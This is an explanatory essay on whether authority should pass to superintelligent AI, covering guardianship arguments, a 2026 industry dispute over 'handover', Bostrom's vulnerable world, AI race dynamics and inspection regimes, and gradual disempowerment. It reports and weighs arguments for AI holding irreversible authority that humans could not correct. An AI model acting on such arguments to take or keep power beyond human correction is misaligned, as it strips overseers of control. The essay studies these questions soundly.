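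Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), applies Estlund's question to voters. An election lets a majority impose a choice on a minority, and that choice may be ignorant. Brennan compares the electorate to a jury. A defendant has a right to competent jurors, so it would be odd if citizens had no comparable right when voters decide whether to start a war. His objection is serious because democracy also forces people to obey decisions they think wrong. The best answer available is that every voter has the same say and the losers can persuade others and win next time, whereas nobody could outvote an AI that held its position permanently.

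People might also vote to appoint the AI. That would give it a better claim to rule, but the claim would come from the vote, not from the AI's wisdom. Voters could appoint a mediocre AI or refuse a brilliant one. A single vote also would not obviously bind people born fifty years later.

### What a guardian would need to know

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by an especially qualified minority "guardianship", after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*. His *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) treats it as the perennial alternative to democracy. Guardians would need to know which ends a society should pursue and how to achieve them, and they would need the virtue to pursue those ends instead of their own interests. Dahl doubted that any group could be trusted to combine all three, and he thought expertise, which is usually narrow, was little evidence of fitness to govern.

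A public health service, for example, might have to choose between intensive care for a few very premature babies and hip operations for thousands of older people. Doctors can estimate how many babies will survive and how many patients will walk without pain, but no medical fact determines how many years of easier walking are worth one child's life. Being better at the medical estimates doesn't automatically entitle someone to decide that too. Similarly, an expert may know that a policy has a 5 per cent chance of failure, but how much risk people should accept depends on what they care about.

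Dahl also answered the familiar comparison between a ruler and a doctor. Patients rely on doctors' superior knowledge, but they choose their doctors and can refuse treatment. People can rely on an expert for some decisions and still keep final control over the important ones, but guardianship would remove that control.

Some of these objections are weaker against a superintelligence than against human guardians. It could know more medicine, law and economics than all human experts combined, so it would not be a narrow specialist. It would have no family to enrich and, if its makers had succeeded, no desire for power. It could interview every citizen at length about their priorities, which no king or committee could do, and choose policies that reflected them. On this view, an AI would not need moral authority of its own, because it would only carry out what people wanted.

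The AI would still have to combine the answers. It would have to decide whether to count everyone equally or give more weight to people with more at stake, and whether to include children, future generations or animals. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, and greater intelligence would not change that. Democracies face the same problem, but they can change their voting systems when enough people object. After an irrevocable handover, people could change the AI's method only if the AI agreed.

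Dahl's objection about virtue would be much weaker if the AI's aims were certain to be good. As long as some doubt remained, people would need a way to remove a bad guardian, and Dahl thought guardianship provided no reliable one. People who had stopped making political decisions would also lose practice in making them, so their chance of governing well after a failure might fall with each generation. The 90 per cent chance of recovery in the earlier arithmetic would then apply only to the first few years.

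Supporters of AI rule can point out that democracies already have something like guardians. Central banks set interest rates without asking voters, and Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that a small group of decision-makers on nuclear strategy had largely escaped democratic control. But legislatures can change a central bank's mandate, and presidents can dismiss generals. Dahl regarded the loss of democratic control over nuclear weapons as a problem for democracies to fix.

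### A benevolent master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection would apply even to an AI that was certain to be kind. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2024), he draws on a republican idea of freedom that Pettit and others revived, in which people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their lives. An enslaved person with a gentle owner may never be whipped, but still depends on the owner's goodwill for every comfort. People would depend in the same way on a superintelligence whose power they could not challenge, however well it treated them. Sparrow compares such people to pets. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, has long predicted something similar without drawing the same conclusion. Mills reports that Musk recently repeated his view that humans will become "like pet Labradors" after superintelligence.

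One reply is that an AI whose aims were provably fixed might not count as something that "could interfere" with people. A human owner who has been kind for years may become cruel tomorrow, but such an AI might be unable to want to harm people, and it would then be misleading to say that they lived at its mercy. Republicans can answer that a ruler's good character, however stable, is not a check on that ruler. They would accept a limit that people could enforce, such as a right to correct the AI or switch it off. If people could use that right in practice, the AI would be closer to a powerful servant than to a master.

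The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the republican idea of freedom. They have argued that the likelihood of interference reduces freedom, and that the mere possibility matters little. A person who lives beside a peaceful giant is less free only to the extent that the giant is likely to stop them from doing things. On this account, a reliably friendly AI might leave people freer than they are now, because it could protect them from violent neighbours, abusive employers and corrupt police. A republican could accept some of this, since those people dominate others too. But handing decisions to the AI would replace many masters, whom people can sometimes escape or play off against each other, with one that nobody could escape.

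If Sparrow is right, refusing a formal handover would not be enough. A superintelligence that could overpower humanity at will would be humanity's master even if every parliament kept its legal powers. Sparrow's objection is therefore partly to building such an AI at all, at least until people know how to restrain it. Someone who believes that superintelligence is coming regardless may reply that a kind master is better than a cruel one. That may well be true, but the reply rests on necessity rather than on the claim that an AI has the right to make decisions because it makes them better.

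### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies quarrelled publicly over these arguments in November 2026. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote on X that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to Castro, Altman also told a *New York Times* conference that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea". Neither man had named Anthropic by 25 November, when the news site Axios published Mills's report.

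Mills reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees had gone further, and had come to agree that superintelligent systems would end up with authority over humanity and that in many cases people should give it to them safely rather than struggle to keep it. Mills did not name the sources, and "some employees" could mean a large part of the company or a small circle. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in the article that chief executive Dario Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

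The report also collected statements by Amodei. In February 2026 he said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, once society had time to adapt. The same month, he argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he suggested that AIs might one day lead research groups and give orders to human scientists. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that year, described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in humans, perhaps by a standard derived from human values. But Amodei also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

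Most of these remarks concern tasks, and fit the early steps of the argument. A scientist who takes orders from an AI can resign, and the AI has no authority outside the laboratory. The remark about the economy comes closest to describing government, because everyone needs an income and few people could opt out. But Amodei was describing one possible future, and did not say the arrangement should be irrevocable.

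Amodei answered on X the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will to AI, and wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, he added that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. This is close to Estlund's position, since an efficient autocrat may decide well and still have no right to rule.

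Amodei then separated governing from the automation of particular tasks. His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Amodei described his view of such automation as mixed. He thought some deployments might have to slow down or stop so that people could adapt to job losses, and that the use of AI to build the next AI might need limits. A second 凤凰网 article reports that he also thought people might want to keep doing some things that AI could do better, to understand and control what mattered to them, and that no single party should make these decisions for society.

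His distinction corresponds to the move from step 4 to step 5. The line is reasonable, though some tasks lie very close to it. Writing software is a task, but whoever writes the software for the next generation of AI helps determine what those AIs will do and whom they will obey. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase in September. Although that figure is not evidence that Claude chose the company's aims, it shows why Amodei singled out building new AI systems as a task that might need limits.

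Amodei also accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automated just as much as Anthropic's. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, sided with him on this point, according to Constantin. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

Commentators disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, and thought the Axios report uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI to write code already lets it make some decisions. The most awkward evidence was an old Anthropic slide, which Mills said had emerged in a lawsuit. It described the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traced it to a 2023 presentation and doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval.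 The slide suggests that someone at Anthropic once thought in these terms, but it is poor evidence of what the company's chief executive believed three years later.

Williams rejected the denial on 5 December, arguing that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The remark about an AI-run economy gives the inference some support. But Amodei has now said that government by AI would be a terrible idea, and this direct statement is stronger evidence of his present view than an inference from older, more speculative passages. Anyone who suspects that he said it for commercial reasons would need evidence of what he says in private or of what Anthropic does. His denial does not settle what his colleagues believe.

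The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, accepts that Amodei calls for democratic control of AI but argues that trying to build machines that replace people is itself undemocratic, because nobody voted for it. His objection applies equally to OpenAI and Meta. A company could answer that nobody voted for the railway or the internet either, and that legislatures remain free to regulate AI. That answer is less convincing from people who expect their product to outperform every human institution, because by their own account legislatures may have little time to act.

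### How many people in AI support a handover

There are only rough estimates of how common handoverism is among people who work on AI. The figure in circulation is Teslo's estimate, reported by Williams, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover and that the view is even more prevalent inside AI companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the essay, and the people a newcomer meets there are not a random sample of the AI safety community, which has no membership list to sample from.

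Other observers agree that the view is common but give no number. Ball, who calls it a "silent consensus", told Mills it was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles. Williams considers it mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has many members in AI companies. Williams (2026) complains in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI. Both have some stake in the answer, since Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic and Williams campaigns against handover. But both also know the people they describe.

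There are prominent exceptions. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the supposed consensus, and that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to keep control by using aligned AIs to monitor and contain the others. Their statements show some opposition inside both companies, but not how widespread it is.

Any count of handoverists would depend heavily on whether people were asked what will happen or what they want. The anonymous developer in Teslo's essay would count as one only under the first question. Mowshowitz believes that most AI companies and their leaders know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan for what to do after they build superintelligence.

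## The argument that only a central power can prevent catastrophe

Some people would accept a central power even if it governed no better than anyone else, because they think nothing weaker could prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or do moderate harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

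### The urn of inventions

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could not have warned other physicists without spreading the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but some of the expelled students would have guessed why. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In a world of billions, a few hundred people might want to destroy a city.

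Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

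There are four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups, as in the story of the easy bomb.
- **Type 2a:** Powerful actors gain from causing mass destruction. In the Cold War, missile submarines gave each superpower a way to retaliate after an attack. If submarines had been easy to track, whoever struck first might have escaped retaliation, and fear alone could have started a war.
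- **Type 2b:** A great many people each do slight harm that adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.
- **Type 0:** A technology carries a hidden risk. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but they had misjudged one ingredient and it yielded 15. A similar mistake in 1945, when scientists calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, could have ended life on Earth.

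Persuasion would do little to reduce the Type 1 risk. Suppose that 10,000 people would gladly destroy civilization, and that the number needed to do it is somewhere between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group would lower the risk only from 100 per cent to about 92.5 per cent. Bostrom, who reasons this way, estimates a reduction of perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

Bostrom therefore proposes policing to prevent Type 1 catastrophes, and global governance to prevent Type 2a and most of Type 2b. Neither offers much protection against Type 0, because even a well-coordinated world would decide to go ahead in those cases. If every expert wrongly believed an AI was friendly and humanity handed the AI its decisions, that would be a Type 0 catastrophe. A central power could not prevent that mistake unless it knew something the experts did not.

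### Bostrom's conditional case for worldwide policing

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extremely effective policing might look like. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, an officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

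One country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger all the others, since a single release of an engineered disease might kill billions. Bostrom therefore pairs policing with a global authority that can compel states. Under his hypothesis, that authority could even be one dominant superpower that imposed its rules in an emergency.

Bostrom says that the case for these measures is strong roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he declines to judge whether it outweighs the danger of despotism. Someone who thinks the hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance of being true has some reason to want stronger policing, but may have better reasons to oppose it.

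If states wait until a black ball appears, they may not act in time. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and disarmed only partly, and a dangerous biological discovery might leave days or hours to respond. Bostrom suggests that states could build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it unused. This would also be risky, because a later government could switch it on.

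### How rivals force one another's hand

In the Type-2 cases, a disaster can happen without anyone wanting it. Scott Alexander described the same problem in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), twelve years before his essay on handover. Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children in return for victory, stands for any competition in which people must give up something they value because their rivals have. In one of Alexander's examples, rats on an island with plenty of food have time to make art. They multiply until food runs short. Rats that give up art to search for food leave more offspring, and eventually no rat makes art. By then, giving up art no longer gets a rat more food than its rivals, because they have all done the same.

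The same thing can happen when two AI laboratories must each decide whether to test a new model carefully or rush it out. In this table, the first number is the benefit to laboratory A and the second is the benefit to laboratory B.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by rushing and 5 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and nothing by being careful. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had been careful.

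A power above the laboratories could change this by fining any that rushed. A fine of more than 3 would make care the better choice in every case. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to be more than 6. Alexander compares such a power to a gardener who decides what may grow, and describes the choice as one between a central authority that risks tyranny and competition that is certain to produce traps like this one.

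A human ruler would also have rivals, and would have to keep generals and officials loyal, often at the country's expense. In 2014, Alexander hoped for a superintelligence that shared human values and was too powerful to have competitors. If the competition argument succeeds, it therefore supports rule by an AI more strongly than rule by a person.

But the laboratories might manage without any ruler. Suppose that each promises to be careful until the other cheats, and to rush in every round after that. A cheat gains 3 at once, by getting 8 instead of 5, and loses 3 in each later round, by getting 2 instead of 5. If *d* is the chance that another round follows each one, the expected number of later rounds is *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). Cheating does not pay when

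3 × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 3,

which means that *d* must be at least one half. Fishing crews who share a harbour for decades easily meet this condition. Laboratories racing to build superintelligence may not, because each may think that the winner of this round will never have to face the loser again.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog reply, objects that Alexander seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and that even 95 per cent selfishness would change the result. It would not change the result here, because a laboratory that cared 5 per cent as much about its rival's benefit as about its own would value mutual care at 5.25, well below the 8 it would get by cheating. It would have to care 60 per cent as much for the two to be equal. Small amounts of goodwill matter more where cheating is only slightly better than cooperating.

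In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. An evolutionary future need not be bad, and few people today would want to undo farming.

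Assadi identifies three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between many parties, or a lasting military advantage for defenders, which would let communities ignore their competitors. If at least one of them is necessary, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three fail. Suppose that a world government is 30 per cent likely, that coordination has a 40 per cent chance without one, and that defensive advantage has a 20 per cent chance without either. The minimum is then

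0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336,

or about 34 per cent. Raising the chance of coordination from 40 to 70 per cent would halve that figure without making a world government any more likely. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination may be the more promising course, partly because a world government could become a global tyranny.

### From fear of AI to a power over every laboratory

Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as a real example of the Type-2a problem. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it was safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. If any laboratory could build an unfriendly AI, and a single one could ruin everybody, someone has to be able to stop every laboratory. In this argument, fear of unfriendly AI leads people towards a central authority, though it might also make them refuse to trust an AI with power.

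In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Governments might also merge the leading projects into one, or the developers might agree to limit how fast AI improved each year. Smaller companies and open-source projects would be exempt. OpenAI wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but admitted that it did not yet know how to design that oversight.

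Assadi explains that the IAEA helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking weapons, but can't use force. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. An AI agency with the same powers could detect some violations but not stop them. An agency that could stop every laboratory would need powers that no international body has.

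OpenAI's later proposals have relied more on cooperation. In "AI progress and recommendations", published in November 2025, it asked the leading laboratories to agree on shared safety principles and proposed working with several governments and their AI safety institutes on risks such as bioterrorism and self-improving AI. Altman returned to the IAEA comparison at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but also warned that centralising AI in one company or country could lead to ruin. The two positions are compatible as long as the agency only inspects and does not control the technology itself.

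An inspection agency might also have to grow. In 2023, OpenAI said that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year, and that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. Inspectors could start with a few very large data centres. If a dangerous AI could later run on much cheaper equipment, they would have to watch smaller firms, then universities, and perhaps eventually people at home. That would change the problem from Type 2a to Type 1. Only AI could watch so many computers, and the designs for a night watchman and an AI Nanny both have an AI prevent rival superintelligences. People who set up inspections because they feared AI could therefore end up giving one AI authority over all the others.

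### Whether worldwide surveillance would make people safer

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, even if some technologies would by default destroy the civilization that invents them. Many dangerous inventions have antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered disease without anyone monitoring the population. Tabarrok thinks faster and broader research would make antidotes more likely to arrive in time.

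In the simplest case, the urn holds one black ball and its antidote. Drawing both together is safe, but drawing one at a time carries a 50 per cent chance of getting the black ball first. With ten such pairs, drawn one ball at a time, the chance that every antidote comes before its black ball is (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand. Faster research helps much more if civilization can survive for a while between discovering a danger and its antidote, which Tabarrok thinks is sometimes possible.

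Discovering an antidote is also only the first step. Moderna's scientists settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so quicker invention could have saved at most two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after more than 1.5 million people had died worldwide, and most people had to wait even longer to get it.

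Tabarrok has a stronger case against the surveillance state itself. A government with the power to prevent disasters might not use it for that purpose, and people would have no reliable way to take the power back. He also expects at least 15 per cent of the population to resent and resist such a state. If the state killed them, it would itself cause devastation by Bostrom's definition.

Another doubt is whether even an accurate surveillance system could prevent catastrophe. Suppose that one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, would commit mass murder with a new weapon. A system that detected 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for every real plotter. Human officers could clear most of them with a lot of work, but the system would still miss 80 plotters. That might be a great success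 if the weapon could destroy only a city block, but the system would be useless if a single attack could kill everybody.

Bostrom's partial answer is that a careful surveillance programme begun in calm times might prevent a panicked government from building a worse one after an attack, and could even reduce the risk of totalitarianism. This is plausible if an attack is likely, but otherwise people would be accepting the danger of the first system to avoid a second that nobody would have built.

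One of Tabarrok's readers suggested that a state with immensely powerful AI would not need to kill dissenters, since they could not threaten it. Tabarrok replied that an aligned superintelligence would make everything go well almost by definition, which does not help us decide whether today's governments should have more power. The reader's defence replaces a surveillance state with an AI ruler, so it depends on the same confidence in the AI's aims as any other handover.

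### Who benefits from the prophecy

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay, James O'Sullivan asks who gains when people believe that only a central power can save them. He argues that the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems they warn about. If extinction is at stake, public debate seems dispensable, and if superintelligence is inevitable, authority should go to whoever can build it most responsibly. Executives who accept both claims can present their own power as regrettable but necessary. Meanwhile, governments neglect harms that AI already causes, such as the constant monitoring of warehouse workers.

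OpenAI's history gives this some support. In November 2023, six months after it called for international inspection, its board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. O'Sullivan takes this as evidence that OpenAI put money ahead of its stated aim of saving humanity as soon as the two conflicted. The staff may have had other motives, including a belief that the board was wrong, but the episode shows how weak the company's internal check was.

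But a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. A company that sells flood barriers profits from talk of floods, but engineers can check the risk by measuring the river. People with less to gain have also warned about superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. And OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have subjected its own most advanced work to inspection while exempting smaller competitors, which is some evidence that the proposal wasn't meant to suppress competition.

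O'Sullivan's argument is more useful against the proposed remedy than against the warning. It gives people a reason to ask whether those who warn of the danger would also hold the power to prevent it. O'Sullivan would still accept international limits on the most dangerous AI research and a requirement that developers demonstrate safety before deployment, and disagrees with OpenAI largely about who should set such limits.

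### One centre or a few shared rules

Even on Bostrom's account, a global authority would only have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate the most dangerous technologies. It would not need the power to make states cooperate on many other issues. Use of the surveillance system could also require permission from several independent bodies, which would divide control over it.

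Several groups have enforced shared rules without a ruler. Assadi cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's study of Alanya, a Turkish fishing town. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered places and assigned them by lot. Each crew moved one place along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. A boat in the wrong place was usually taking another crew's spot, so that crew had good reason to report it. On a much larger scale, states agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

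New technology might help rivals trust one another. States could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the machine. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to write nuclear inspection software that looked sound but gave false results. Assadi reports that the winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

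Agreements of this kind work when the parties can see a violation in time, punish it, and survive it. They can survive a fisher who cheats and takes some fish, or a factory that makes a banned chemical and slightly damages the ozone layer. The case for one final authority is strongest when a single violation could kill everyone and nobody could see it coming, because punishment afterwards would be useless and the other states could not tolerate even one that refused to take part.

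Whether AI creates such a situation depends on two things nobody yet knows. One is how cheap it will become to build a dangerous AI. As long as it takes enormous data centres, a few governments could monitor one another's, as they do in *AI 2040*. The other is whether well-defended societies, with many capable AIs of their own, could contain a single unfriendly one. If they could, a secret project would not end civilization, and governments could treat it much like other serious crimes. Otherwise, a treaty would have to prevent every violation, and its members would come under growing pressure to let one authority, or one AI, enforce it.

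## How authority passes to AI without a decision to give it up

Unlike a treaty or a formal handover, a gradual drift of authority to AI can happen without anyone proposing it. It happens if many organisations each rely on AI a little more, for good reasons of their own.

### From good advice to a veto nobody can use

Suppose a bank buys an AI that recommends which loan applications to approve, and a loan officer reviews each recommendation. The officer catches half of the AI's mistakes but also overturns 3 per cent of its correct recommendations. If the AI gets 20 of every 100 applications wrong, the officer removes 10 errors and adds 2.4, so the review reduces the total from 20 to 12.4. A later model gets only 2 of every 100 wrong. At the same rates, the officer now removes 1 error and adds 2.94, so the bank makes almost twice as many mistakes with the review as without it.

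More generally, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overturns. The review reduces errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

With the bank's figures, this stops being true once the AI's error rate falls below about 5.7 per cent, even though the officer is as good as ever. A manager who looked only at the number of mistakes would then be right to end the review. But a reviewer who prevents one ruinous mistake in ten years may still be worth keeping, and banks have little data on mistakes that rare.

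Banks that keep the review then have to compete with banks that have dropped it. Suppose that banks without a review grow by 10 per cent a year, banks with one grow by 3 per cent, and 90 per cent of the market starts with a review. Unreviewed lending would take about 33 years to reach half the market. Managers would copy a successful rival long before then, so imitation probably drives drift more than bankruptcy does. A tax office has no rival that could put it out of business, so the pressure to drop reviews is weaker and comes mostly from budgets.

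People also get worse at work they no longer do. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. This was not a randomised experiment, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

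Skills can decline before AI can do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in abilities they expect AI to replace. The shortage of skilled people then makes AI necessary sooner.

By this stage the bank's directors can still overrule the AI, but they have no staff who could tell them which loans to change. A formal power can remain in law for centuries after it stops being usable in practice. The British monarch may still legally refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708. Monarchs have followed their ministers' advice for so long that a refusal would now cause a constitutional crisis. Few people regret this, because the authority passed to politicians whom voters can remove.

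### Why institutions have needed people

How much harm drift does may depend on whether institutions would keep serving people after people stopped running them, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they can't work without them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. They call the process in which people lose this influence gradual disempowerment. It could happen without an AI that seeks power or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

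In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and for more than a century about 60 per cent of national output has gone to pay for labour. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee to people who can pay for it, and most of those customers can pay because someone needs their work too. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

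People might still grow richer for a while. But if their income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of all spending would fall from nearly 100 per cent to about 2 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and warn that apparent prosperity could hide it. It would become absolute if people had to bid against AI businesses for land and energy and could no longer afford basic needs. For example, a data-centre company could outbid a farmer for a field even if the farmer's income had doubled.

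Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues follow him. If AI businesses paid the taxes and AI systems did the policing and paperwork, governments would have less reason to respond to citizens. Soldiers can also refuse orders. In October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and East German forces that could have stopped them did not shoot. Autonomous weapons would hold fire in such a case only if someone had designed them to.

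The closest comparison is with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway remained a democracy after it struck oil in 1969, but its government still needs Norwegians to staff its schools and its army. The evidence from oil only weakly supports the idea that governments become less democratic when they depend less on their citizens. A fully automated state would depend on its people much less than any oil state does, so it might also behave much worse.

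Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief could harm its followers, but one that destroyed whole communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on ideas themselves, so a harmful idea might outlive the people it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then make models from other companies behave similarly. Sydney is a modest example because it spread largely through people who found it fascinating.

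### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Machines have been replacing labour for two centuries, and most people have become better off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. An AI that could do both would leave people with little to move on to. This argument depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly all mental work, and is much weaker if people keep doing large parts of that work.

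Kulveit and colleagues think voters would find it hard to notice what was happening and stop it, because AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. But the tobacco companies eventually lost much of that fight, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 11 per cent in 2023. Voters and regulators had time to win because tobacco companies had not also taken over people's jobs and the running of government ministries. Countries that refused to automate might also fall behind, leaving the most power in countries whose people had the least influence.

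Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI and sharing out the money would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, but the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Pensioners complicate this argument, because political parties compete for their votes even though many receive more from the state than they pay in. The state still needs workers, who expect to be pensioners one day, and that may be part of the explanation, but pensioners' own votes clearly help them too.

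People might instead keep their influence by owning the AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But they lost it slowly. The House of Lords kept its veto over most laws until 1911, and many aristocratic families are still rich. Human owners of AI companies might have similarly long to protect themselves, although AI could shorten that time.

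Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, objects that the worry reflects the perspective of people at the top of society. He is replying to the columnist Ezra Klein, whose father, a mathematician, saw AI solve central problems of his field in an afternoon. That was a loss for a small group of experts, but most people already live in a world that others understand better than they do. Fondacaro thinks it matters more which institutions and markets AI enters. His point is an argument against the idea that people must understand everything around them to be free, but it is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who worry that the experts and officials whom ordinary people now rely on will no longer need ordinary people.

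*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that institutions stopped serving people before AI arrived. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions serve people fairly well, and they mention slavery-like exploitation and lobbying as failures. If the post is right, people have less left to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but AI could still take away what remains.

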